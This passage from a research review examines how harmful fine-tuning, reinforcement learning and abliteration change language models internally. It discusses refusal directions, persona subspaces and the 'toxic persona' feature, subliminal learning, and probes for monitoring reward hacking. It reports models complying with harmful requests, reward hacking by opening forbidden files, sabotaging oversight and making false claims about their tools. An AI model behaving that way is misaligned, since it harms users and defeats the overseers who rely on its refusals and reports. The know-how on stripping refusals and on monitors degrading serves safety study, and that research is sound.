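*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* shows a large gap between activations and weights in a real model. Changing activations along its persona subspace strongly affects misalignment, but the subspace accounts for only 0.3% of the weight change in published misaligned models, and subtracting that part did not reduce their misalignment. Another experiment stopped two types of weight matrix from learning to write along the subspace, and the model still became misaligned at a rate of 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the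 restriction. Later layers can apparently turn many other weight changes into movement along the subspace.

The training method can also change the structure of an update. Drake and Eberstadt cite work by Shuttleworth and colleagues, who found that LoRA adds prominent new directions to the weight matrices, while full fine-tuning stays closer to their original structure. Two models trained on the same data, one with each method, could have quite different weights and still show similar shifts in their activations.

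## Different training methods, same harmful behavior

The safety team's two models were trained by different methods, but most of the models whose directions and attention heads researchers have compared learned by imitation. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Md Rysul Kabir and Zoran Tiganj made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests in three ways: supervised training, reinforcement learning and abliteration, the weight edit that suppresses refusal. On two sets of harmful requests, all the resulting models scored close to 5 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then examined whether the models had also failed in the same way internally.

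### Four comparisons of three routes

One comparison measured how far each altered model's activations had moved from the base model's at each layer, using linear CKA and RSA on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts.

In another test, the models rated harmful requests instead of answering them, scoring how clearly each request broke safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely an answer was to contain usable harmful instructions. Kabir and Tiganj took the ratings from the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options, so badly formatted replies could not affect the results.

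They also tested whether a model became less harmful when prompted to consider, before answering, whether the request was unsafe. Finally, they tried to repair the models by patching in the base model's component along its refusal direction, with an adjustable strength λ. A strength of 1 restores the base value exactly, and a larger one overshoots it. They tried many layers and strengths and reported the best repair.

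| | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the base model (CKA and RSA) | Lowest | Highest, with most drift in later layers | Near reinforcement learning in Qwen, but drifts from much earlier layers in Llama |
| Rating harmful requests | Collapses | About as good as the base model | Somewhat worse in Qwen, near the base model in Llama |
| Harmfulness before and after the reflection prompt, Qwen | 4.8 → 4.1 | 5.0 → 1.0 | Moderate drop |
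| The same, Llama | 4.9 → 2.5 | 5.0 → 2.7 | Larger drop than in Qwen |
| Restoring the refusal direction | No repair | Partial repair | Strong repair |

Kabir and Tiganj conclude that the three routes produce three kinds of failure. In their reading, abliteration suppresses one local feature, reinforcement learning leaves the model's safety representations mostly intact but redirects its behavior, and supervised training changes the model so broadly that a single direction can't repair it.

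### Problems with the three-way reading

The reflection results support this reading only in Qwen, where harmfulness fell by 4.0 points after reinforcement learning and 0.7 after supervised training. In Llama, it fell by 2.3 points after reinforcement learning and 2.4 after supervised training. Kabir and Tiganj describe the supervised models as hardly sensitive to reflection, which is wrong for Llama.

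General damage to the models could explain much of the effects of supervised training. The supervised Llama model solved 2.4% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 76.9% for the base model, and its score on a programming test fell from 68.3% to zero. The other two routes left both scores within two points of the base model's. The supervised Qwen model kept most of its math ability, but its score for following explicit instructions fell from 68.9% to 24.9%.

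Models this impaired may rate harmful requests inaccurately because they can no longer use a rating scale. Asking them to rate something unrelated to harm, such as a request's formality, would test this. The ratings also covered only harmful requests, so a model that gave every request the highest rating would have appeared to recognize harm perfectly.

The models' behavior also differed more than the scores near 5 suggest. On requests pooled from two other benchmarks, the supervised Llama model complied 46% of the time and the reinforcement learning model 81%. The rates for Qwen were closer, at 67% and 74%.

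The amount of training also differed. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 100 times as high for supervised training (10⁻⁴) as for reinforcement learning (10⁻⁶). With the optimizer used here, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so 300 steps of reinforcement learning could move it by about 0.0003. Supervised training at its full learning rate could move it that far in three steps.

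Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that this mismatch may explain part of the difference in drift. Stopping supervised training early left the models noticeably less compliant, but continuing did more damage. A lower learning rate might have avoided both problems. Kabir and Tiganj also didn't repeat any training run with another random seed, so it is unclear how much two runs of the same route would differ.

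Linear CKA can't detect a vector added equally to every activation, so the reinforcement learning models could have had a large shift of this kind and still looked close to the base model. The RSA in this study used cosine distance, which can detect such a shift, and it ranked the routes the same way. This makes a large hidden shift less likely, but reporting the average shifts would have tested for it more directly.

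### Recognizing harm and refusing

Other work supports the idea that a model can recognize that a request is harmful and still comply. Zhao and colleagues experimented with separate harmfulness and refusal directions, and their results suggest that the two are at least partly independent. They also found that some jailbreak prompts, which trick a model into answering harmful requests, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong.

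A detector called Latent Guard uses the harmfulness signal. On harmful requests disguised with persuasive arguments, it was right 75% of the time in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests. *HARC* fine-tunes models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, which makes them harder for attacks to suppress.

Supervised training probably doesn't destroy harm recognition, since the harmfulness signal survived when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the collapsed ratings, because Kabir and Tiganj measured what their models reported, while Zhao and colleagues measured the signal in their models' activations. A damaged model might keep the signal but be unable to report it. The fine-tuning by Zhao and colleagues may also have been gentler. Applying Zhao and colleagues'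 detector to the supervised Qwen and Llama models would help distinguish these explanations.

The repair results can also be interpreted in more than one way. Abliteration removes the refusal direction, so it is unsurprising that putting it back repairs the model. It is more puzzling that the reinforcement learning models complied with harmful requests, because they kept much of the base model's separation between harmful and harmless requests along that direction.

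The invented model whose refusal threshold rose to 2.5 shows how this could happen. Resetting f to its base value changes nothing, because training never changed f. Adding 1 to f brings the total from 2 to 3, and the model refuses again. A repair that can raise f above its base value could therefore succeed even though training left the refusal signal intact. Reporting the result at λ = 1 separately would help distinguish a weakened signal from one that later layers use differently.

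The models' answers to questions about things that don't exist also suggest that training taught them to comply with almost anything. The reinforcement learning models made up information in 97% to 99% of cases, compared with 61% for the base Qwen model and 16% for the base Llama model. The supervised models did so about as often, at 97% to 98%. In Llama, another 50 steps of reinforcement learning on admitting limitations cut the rate to 2%, but the model still answered harmful requests.

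### Refusal along several directions

Restoring one direction is a complete test only if refusal depends on one direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) claimed that it does, after finding that removing a single direction made chat models answer harmful requests and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later studies found that refusal has a more complicated structure.

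Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimization instead of subtracting averages. They found whole cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …

of perpendicular directions b₁, b₂ and so on, as long as none of the λs is negative and at least one is positive. Adding any direction in the cone causes refusals, and removing it causes compliance.

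They also showed that perpendicular directions need not be independent. Removing one direction at an early layer can change how strongly another is expressed at a later layer, even if the two have a cosine of 0. The researchers therefore looked for directions that stay unaffected when another is removed, and still found several that control refusal. So a low cosine between the changes made by two fine-tuning routes is weak evidence that the routes act through separate mechanisms.

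Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing requests for hate speech, questions with missing information and tasks the model can't do. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. They computed most of the directions by comparison with the same pool of harmless prompts, which tends to raise the cosines, so the real differences may be larger.

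Steering along any of these directions made models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The directions differed mainly in how the refusals were worded. Removing a direction had a more selective effect. Without the safety direction, models refused almost no harmful requests, but they still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or unsupported, or that treated the model as a person.

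If supervised training disrupted refusal along several directions, restoring only one might not repair it, even if the model still recognized harm. The partial repair after reinforcement learning doesn't show which direction that training changed, because adding any refusal direction makes a model refuse more. Kabir and Tiganj could learn more by restoring several directions at once and checking whether the repaired models still answer harmless requests.

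### The method's effect without harmful training

Supervised training also changes models more than reinforcement learning does when the task is harmless. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models on math and programming with each method. Across 60 combinations of model and alignment measure, scores moved by an average of 4.96 percentage points after supervised training and 1.53 after reinforcement learning.

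They also measured how far apart each model placed opposite examples of a concept, such as requests it should refuse and requests it should answer:

ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after training / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before training

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for the two groups. Supervised training pushed the ratio below 1 for several concepts, including refusal, but reinforcement learning left it close to 1. The ratio measures only the distance between the groups, so the direction from one to the other could have changed completely without affecting the ratio.

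*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports a similar contrast in features, which are recurring activation patterns extracted by a separate network. Supervised training added many features that the base model lacked, and reinforcement learning added few. These results make it likely that some of the drift in the supervised Qwen and Llama models was unrelated to harmful content. Kabir and Tiganj trained no harmless models for comparison, so we don't know how much.

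The difference may come less from the algorithm than from the source of the training answers. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, which were already fairly probable, whereas supervised training can push it toward text it would hardly ever write. *RL's Razor* tested this on science questions with four algorithms. The two that used the model's own answers changed the base model's output probabilities less than the two that used outside answers, whether or not the algorithm also penalized wrong answers. Supervised training on answers written by a reinforcement learning model caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself.

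A researcher could run the same experiment on harmful compliance by training a fresh copy of the base model to imitate the reinforcement learning model's harmful answers. If the copy's activations stayed close to the base model's and it still recognized harm, the source of the answers would explain the contrast better than the training method would.

### The same pairs under different objectives

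Puri and Prakash held the training pairs fixed and varied the objective. Most of their work concerned reward models, which score answers and supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A reward model's score is the dot product of its final activation h with a readout vector w:

score = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos α

where α is the angle between them, so a smaller angle means a higher score. In the Llama-based reward model, sound answers started at an average angle of 77.9° and harmful ones at 92.8°, a gap of 14.9° in favor of sound answers.

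Training on 1,000 pairs with the harmful answer marked as better reversed the gap, leaving harmful answers ahead by 1.05° to 1.42°. A control copy, trained to prefer polite answers on data with no harmful advice, ended with sound answers still ahead, but by only 1.19°. About 85% of the change after harmful training therefore also occurred in the control, and the remaining 15% or so reversed the model's preference. Without the control, a study could easily have mistaken the large shared change for the cause of the harm.

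The control still preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of test pairs, perhaps because its polite answers were often less specific.

Puri and Prakash also trained the corresponding language models on the same pairs. Supervised training taught the models to imitate the harmful answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) raised the probability of each harmful answer relative to the sound one. In Llama, supervised training narrowed the angle between the activations for sound and harmful answers from 19° to 8° or 9°, but DPO widened it to between 51° and 56°. The angle changed in the same directions in Qwen3-8B, but by much less.

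This is good evidence that the objective can affect internal geometry even when the pairs are the same. But the two methods also produced different behavior. DPO raised Llama's preference for harmful answers more than supervised training did, yet none of the DPO models' 800 answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 1.2% to 8% after supervised training.

### Reward hacking and refusal unlearning

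Research on reward hacking has concentrated on detecting it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) trained models on number puzzles where they could collect the reward by opening a forbidden file, and used a direction from the model's activations to adjust the reward and discourage this. A probe trained on the original model became less reliable in some of the trained models, but new probes scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint, so the information was still readable. A safety team may therefore need labeled examples from each new model to keep its monitor working.

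It is often unclear what a reward-hacking direction represents. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) raises the possibility that its steering direction mostly reflects pressure to finish the task and stop reasoning. Such a direction could easily appear both in two models that hack for different reasons and in honest models.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) extracted separate directions for shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. Each direction classified all 20 of its held-out sentence pairs correctly. This shows that the model represents such sentences differently, but not that it uses the directions when it hacks.

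A good way to track changes during training is to give every checkpoint the same material. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probes each checkpoint as it assesses a fixed set of candidate solutions. If the model wrote its own solutions, the probe might only detect whichever trick the model was using at the time.

Some of these models learned to hack through reinforcement learning, but those in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) learned by imitating demonstrations. None of the five studies appears to compare the two training methods in the same base model.

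Researchers have studied refusal unlearning mainly for how its effects spread. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) removed refusals about either cybersecurity or safety from a Mistral and a Qwen model, then measured refusals in seven areas. Unlearning could also lower refusals in areas it hadn't targeted, and safety unlearning spread more than cybersecurity unlearning. Areas whose concept vectors were more similar in early layers were more susceptible. This similarity may help predict where the damage will spread, but the evidence is limited because the study unlearned only two concepts. The study also compares topics within one method, so it can't show whether unlearning and abliteration change a model in the same way.

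### A direction copied from teacher to student

In subliminal learning, two models can share a direction because one learned it from the other. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the animal and trained a student model on the rest. The student often acquired the same preference, even though the numbers looked unrelated to animals.

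The instruction shifted the teacher's activations by an average vector v_teacher. The researchers compared this with Δh, the student's average shift from the base model:

similarity = cos(v_teacher, Δh)

The similarity rose steadily as the student trained, but it stayed around 0.1 for students trained on numbers from a teacher with neutral instructions. The study of the three harmful routes lacks this kind of baseline.

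Interventions confirmed that the direction influenced the preference. Adding the student's shift to the base model made it express the preference more often. Resetting the student's activations to the base model's values along that direction removed more than half of the effect. Students acquired almost none of the preference when trained on numbers the teacher wrote with v_teacher removed.

Students even learned random vectors that researchers had added to a teacher, though these vectors carried no recognizable trait. A student seems to copy whatever direction its teacher has, so the similarity between them doesn't mean that different kinds of training naturally converge on that direction. The copying also depends on the training method, since students acquired the preferences with low-rank adapters but not when training updated all the weights.

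The main experiments involved preferences for animals, and most of the teachers got their trait from instructions. Blank and colleagues also found that one vector explained most of the effect when the teacher was fine-tuned instead. Whether a misaligned teacher passes on its misalignment direction in the same way is still untested.

### Missing comparisons

Several useful internal comparisons still seem to be missing:

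- **Reward hacking from demonstrations and from reinforcement learning**, using the same base model and tasks.
- **Refusal unlearning and abliteration.** Both target refusal, so a researcher could test whether restoring the same direction repairs both models.
- **A misaligned teacher's student and a model trained directly on harmful answers.** Comparing their shifts would show whether learning from harmless-looking data leads to the same change.
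- **Emergent misalignment from imitation and from reinforcement learning**, using the same base model and the same amount of data.

The last comparison is closest to the safety team's problem. Wang and colleagues found related persona features after supervised training and reinforcement learning, but they started from a different model for each method, and supervised training produced misalignment in far fewer steps. According to Puri and Prakash, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) trained open models both ways with matched numbers of samples, and reinforcement learning caused more misalignment after a short warm-up. To match behavior as well, a researcher could save checkpoints from both runs and compare the shifts at checkpoints with similar misalignment rates.

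## Was the shared structure there before fine-tuning?

Two fine-tuning routes can make similar internal changes through construction or recruitment. In construction, each route builds the same structure because the training data reward the same thing. In recruitment, both routes strengthen a structure that the base model already had. With recruitment, a safety team could find the relevant direction in the base model, before anyone has trained a misbehaving version, and monitor every fine-tune for it. With construction, the team would need examples of misbehavior from each new model.

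Comparing only the fine-tuned models can't show whether the shared structure was there before fine-tuning. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour*, a study of adapter weights by Arturi and colleagues, found relatively high cosine similarities between the weight updates from different narrow tasks. But these similarities could also arise if runs that start from the same weights and use similar data create the same new structure.

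Steering the base model is more informative. If the base model's later layers already turn a high value of some quantity m into a harmful answer, and fine-tuning raises m, then raising m in the base model would also produce harmful answers. If fine-tuning instead creates a new quantity q, along with later weights that respond to it, raising q in the base model would do nothing. Bakman and colleagues got misaligned answers by steering base models with directions from fine-tuned ones. This favors the view that fine-tuning recruits an existing mechanism, although steering can also activate a pathway that fine-tuning never used. Fine-tuning might also do some of both, for example by building a new link from medical questions to the existing m.

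### Old features in fine-tuned models

Wang and colleagues looked for old structure using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation h into a few features from a large dictionary:

a = TopK(W(h − c))

ĥ = c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each feature has a direction dᵢ, and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to 0. Training adjusts W, c and the directions to bring the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, many of them come to match something recognizable, such as sarcasm. This autoencoder had 2.1 million features, and 64 could be active for any one token.

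The researchers trained the dictionary on the middle layer of the pretrained version of GPT-4o, using pretraining text. It therefore describes the model as it was before chat training and harmful fine-tuning. They then measured how much each feature's average activation on the evaluation prompts rose after harmful fine-tuning, and steered the original chat model with the 1,000 features that rose most. The ten that controlled misalignment best produced misaligned answers when added to the original model and reduced misalignment when subtracted from the fine-tuned models.

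The most effective feature activates on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and on jailbreaks in which a user tells a chatbot to adopt a persona. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine relate to sarcastic text, such as long passages of deliberately bad advice.

A fixed dictionary biases the analysis toward recruitment, because it can describe a change only in terms of old features. If fine-tuning created a new direction with a cosine of 0.4 with the toxic persona direction, the change could appear in the autoencoder as a stronger toxic persona feature, even though 84% of the new direction's squared length lies elsewhere. Checking whether reconstruction error grew after fine-tuning would help detect this. A crosscoder, which learns one dictionary from the original and fine-tuned models, is another option. The steering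 results avoid the problem because they show that the old features can cause misaligned answers in a model that has had no harmful fine-tuning.

### Which features recur

The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the supervised datasets in the main comparison, including advice and insecure code. Other features depended on the data.

| Training data | Features | Behavior |
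|---|---|---|
| Obviously wrong advice | Sarcasm and satire, sarcasm in fiction | More satirical or absurd answers |
| Subtly wrong advice | Understatement | Fewer recommendations of illegal acts |
| Insecure code | The pattern least like the others | Less misalignment overall, but more talk of control or privacy violations |

These features also have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with the sarcasm and satire feature increased factual errors. Two fine-tuned models can therefore share one feature and differ in the rest.

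When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written answers and code, the models gave some misaligned answers, mostly when they were also becoming incoherent, but the toxic persona feature was not very active. The feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of a synthetic dataset was harmful, while the misalignment score was still zero. A monitor for this feature might therefore give an early warning when a model is trained on partly harmful synthetic data, but miss misalignment that comes from training on human-written data.

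*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a similar comparison but prioritizes features that rank highly in several domains. This is a sensible way to look for shared features, but because it favors features that recur, recurrence among the selected features is not evidence that the routes share them.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

The autoencoder comparison covers fine-tunes of GPT-4o. For o3-mini, which was trained with reinforcement learning, the evidence about personas comes from its written reasoning. References to an alternative persona, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy", appeared on substantially more prompts in the reasoning of models rewarded for wrong answers than in that of models rewarded for correct answers. This fits the persona explanation, but written reasoning is part of a model's behavior, so it doesn't show that reinforcement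 learning made a counterpart of the toxic persona feature more active.

After reinforcement learning, versions of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than safety-trained ones, while supervised training on GPT-4o showed no such difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers. That would make sense, because reinforcement learning can only reward harmful answers that the model sometimes writes.

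The researchers also trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests by imitating 6,000 examples. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models. It also made more false claims about tools it couldn't use and sabotaged oversight more often. In the original GPT-4o, steering with a feature for descriptions of crimes increased sabotage the most, and steering with a feature for deception increased the false claims the second most. Reward hacking may therefore involve a set of features that only partly overlaps with the set behind bad advice.

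### Persona vectors and the easier solution

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found trait directions, called persona vectors, without an autoencoder. A persona vector is a model's average activations when a prompt asks it to show a trait, such as being evil, minus its average activations when a prompt asks for the opposite. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a persona vector can be extracted automatically from just a written description of the trait. Li and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found broad shifts along these vectors after narrow fine-tuning.

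Researchers can extract a persona vector from the base model alone, without a misaligned fine-tune. But if fine-tuning shifts the model along that vector, the shift could still reflect a new structure that happens to point in a similar direction. When Chen and colleagues penalized movement along a trait direction during training, the model learned the trait along other directions. Fine-tuning may therefore use an existing direction only when that is easy, and otherwise use a different one.

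*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* helps explain why fine-tuning would easily learn a direction that already existed. Broad misalignment reaches a lower training loss than the narrow solution learned under a penalty, and it has more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining data.

One possible reason the general solution is easier to learn is that it needs only a high m, while the narrow solution also needs m to be low when the topic isn't medical. The dataset contains only medical questions, so only the penalty pushes the model to learn that extra condition.

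Simplicity alone doesn't prove that m existed before fine-tuning, because a new structure can also be simple. m's influence on how the model predicts pretraining text is better evidence, since a direction that the model already used to predict text should have more effect there. In a related experiment, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. None produced a solution that fit the data equally well and was clearly better aligned. On the larger question sets, the largest such improvement in alignment was only 2 to 5 points out of 100.

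### A subspace from the untouched model

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, published by Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf in July 2026, is the most direct test of whether fine-tuning uses a structure already in the model. Nadaf extracted the structure from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before loading any harmful fine-tune.

The model first answered 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) under a neutral prompt. It then processed every answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The answer's tokens were identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the description. Nadaf averaged this difference over the answer's tokens at each of 24 layers, which gave 288 vectors per domain, and kept the four directions that best summarized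 them.

The overlap between two domains' subspaces is the average squared cosine of their four principal angles:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

Random subspaces would have an overlap of 4/5,120, or about 0.00078. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, 657 times as high, and even the least similar pair (medicine and code) had an overlap of 0.479.

The chance level is very easy to exceed, though. With the same procedure, topic subspaces overlapped across domains by 0.455, and style subspaces overlapped even more than the persona ones. Much of the persona overlap of 0.513 may therefore come from using similar prompts in every domain.

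Even so, the persona directions capture more than style or topic. The part shared by the four persona subspaces lies mostly outside the corresponding style part, and its overlap with the topic part is only 0.097, although that is above the 0.0016 expected by chance.

So far, this shows only that the model represents information in the prompt about the speaker, which is not surprising. The case for recruitment depends on whether harmful fine-tuning uses the same directions. The three published advice models shifted in closely similar ways, but that doesn't settle the question. None of them was trained on insecure code, and similar shifts don't show that training needed this particular subspace.

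### Removing the subspace during training

Nadaf tested this by removing a version of the subspace at three layers throughout fine-tuning. Adherence in the table measures, from 0 to 1, how well the model learned to give the bad advice it was trained on.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Remove the subspace throughout training | 0.0% | 0.000 |
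| Remove a random subspace throughout training | 27.5% | |
| Keep weight updates from pointing along the subspace | 26.6% | 0.819 |
| Allow only weight updates along the subspace | 11.5% | 0.507 |
| Add the subspace to the untouched model | Up to 45.4% | |

The last row is strong evidence that the base model already had a pathway from these directions to misaligned answers. Misalignment rose steadily with how strongly the directions were added, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. Random vectors of equal size produced no misaligned answers.

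Removing the subspace during training is harder to interpret because it also eliminated the behavior the data were meant to teach. A model that never learns to give bad medical advice has nothing to generalize to other topics. The result could mean that the subspace spreads misalignment, or only that the model can't learn to give bad advice without it. The subspace came from descriptions of a speaker who gives reckless guidance, so removing it may have left the model unable to represent such a speaker.

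Adherence isn't a fully separate measurement either, because Nadaf scored it on the same alignment scale as the misaligned answers. Anything that makes all the answers safer will also lower adherence. A clearer result would be a model that still gave bad advice in the training domain but behaved well elsewhere, and none of Nadaf's interventions produced such a model.

Removal during training reduced misalignment much more than removal from a finished model, which reduced it by only about a third. The result from restricting weight updates is not perfectly comparable with either, because that run trained only two types of weight matrix, while ordinary fine-tuning trained seven.

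All these results come from one 14-billion-parameter model. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt also reduced misalignment in two other sizes of Qwen2.5 by removing a direction during training. When they instead steered away from the direction during training, misalignment rose from 24% to 51% in a 7-billion-parameter model, possibly because steering subtracted a fixed amount that training could compensate for.

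Nadaf started from a model that had already been trained to follow instructions, so the subspace could come from either pretraining or that later training. Repeating the extraction on the original pretrained model would help show which. Nadaf also cites Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), who trace persona directions back into pretraining.

### Author or side effect

Nadaf contrasts two explanations of why fine-tuning on a narrow task changes behavior on unrelated ones. In the first, bad training answers are evidence about what kind of author wrote them. The model becomes more likely to write as that author, whose character affects answers on every topic. In the second, training moves the weights in directions that help with the narrow task and happen to affect unrelated behavior.

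To compare them, Nadaf measured whether the first training update raised the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Insecure code raised it more than the same code presented as teaching material, which supports the author explanation. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets had in common.

Ordinary chat data also pushed the model in the misaligned direction, slightly more consistently than insecure code did (cosine 0.0233 versus 0.0192), so most of the early movement is unrelated to harmful intent. After training, the insecure-code models tended to give misaligned answers less often (1.8% to 5.2% of the time) than the teaching-material models (4.5% to 8.0%), which is the opposite of what the author explanation predicts.

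Another test spread a fixed amount of bad data over four domains. If the model is learning about an author, recklessness in several fields should be stronger evidence of a reckless author than recklessness in one. Training on the mixture raised the probability of misaligned answers more than adding together four separately trained adapters, but the result reversed when the measure also counted changes in the probability of aligned answers. The four-domain model misbehaved on 26.9% of judged answers, versus an average of 15.4% for the single-domain models, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

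Nadaf favors the explanation that training treats bad data as information about an author. The steering results are good evidence that the pathway existed before fine-tuning, but the evidence for the author explanation is much weaker.

### Misbehavior falls with distance

Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. They argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, which is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. To test this, they measured how far each evaluation prompt was from the average training prompt in the base model's activations:

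distance = 1 − cos(h(prompt), average training activation)

They sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20, and averaged the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers in each group. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. For the base models' own answers it was −0.07, so the pattern isn't just due to some prompts leading to worse answers from any model.

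Averaging over groups makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. If r is the correlation for single prompts and each group has n prompts, the correlation for groups is roughly

r(groups) = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/n)

A correlation of −0.23 for single prompts is enough to give −0.73 for groups of 20. Li and colleagues also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, though they found the pattern at many layers.

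Distance from the training data may partly be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is. In the three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. This relationship wasn't strong for insecure code, so open-endedness can't explain the whole result.

Distance also failed to predict how adding random tokens to the end of a question changed the harmfulness of the answers, with correlations of at most 0.12 in magnitude. A direction fitted to predict harmfulness from the base model's activations did much better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. The base model's representations therefore contain information about where misbehavior will appear, but distance to the average training prompt captures only part of it.

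### Models prompted to be evil

Li and colleagues then compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with base models prompted to act evil and with base models shown eight examples of evil answers. The table shows the correlation between distance and harmfulness for each group.

| Model | Fine-tuned | Evil prompt | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
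| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | 0.43 |

They conclude that prompted models show no trend with distance, and that fine-tuning therefore differs from adopting a persona. But the evil prompt's average of −0.08 combines strong trends in opposite directions. In Olmo, the prompted model's correlation was about the same as the fine-tuned model's, while in Gemma it was strongly positive. Still, across the four models in the table, fine-tuning produced a consistent negative trend and prompting did not.

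Even a consistent difference would not rule out a recruited persona. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activation for a prompt x by

shift(x) = k(x)v

where v is an old persona direction and k(x) is how strongly the prompt activates it. If k is 0.9 for a question about medicine and 0.2 for a request to sort a list, the model misbehaves more on the first, although both shifts have exactly the same direction. An evil prompt comes before every question, so it might make k equal to 0.9 for both. Fine-tuning and prompting would then use the same direction and still have different relationships with distance.

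The distance result is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning turns on an evil persona equally for all prompts. To test whether v is the same everywhere, a researcher could compute the average shift separately for prompts near the training data and for prompts far from it. If the two averages differed only in length, the two accounts would be compatible. If they also differed in direction, fine-tuning would be affecting the two groups differently.

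### What the base model fixes in advance

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* provides some evidence for a common shift of varying strength. The researchers took the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the training prompts and used them to reconstruct the shift on each evaluation prompt. With 128 directions, the cosine similarity between the reconstructed and real shifts was about 0.7 to 0.9. At layer 32, shifts were easier to reconstruct for evaluation prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning. This overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in reconstruction quality, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it accounted for only 26%.

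The same study predicted alignment scores from activations recorded before the harmful fine-tuning. These predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between prompts, whether the activations came from the pretrained model or the instruction-tuned one. Much of the pattern is therefore predictable before training, but not all of it can be, because different datasets produce different patterns of misbehavior in the same base model.

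In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suggest how structure that existed before fine-tuning could spread misbehavior without any persona. Superposition means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. If the direction for bad medical advice has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction for malice, moving an activation 2 units along the first raises its component along the second by 0.6. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes their main finding as a shared geometry between the training data and a harmful direction, which pushes the model's answers toward harm.

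This explanation is compatible with recruitment, because the overlap exists before fine-tuning. It is also consistent with Li and colleagues' claim that spread depends on what the training data resemble. In this explanation, unlike Nadaf's author explanation, the spread is a side effect of where the features lie. Training on two datasets whose authors are equally reckless, but which overlap differently with harmful features, would help separate the two explanations.

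Askin and colleagues used the same misaligned teacher to train students on different material, such as math problems. The material affected how much misalignment a student acquired, but the teacher determined which tasks and topics the misalignment affected most. This is harder to explain simply by distance from the student's training prompts, because changing those prompts should then have shifted the misbehavior to different tasks and topics.

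The student and teacher started from the same aligned model, so the student may have strengthened the same pre-existing structure that its teacher did. But the teacher's probabilities also carry detailed information about its behavior, and a student could learn the pattern from them without drawing on any existing structure.

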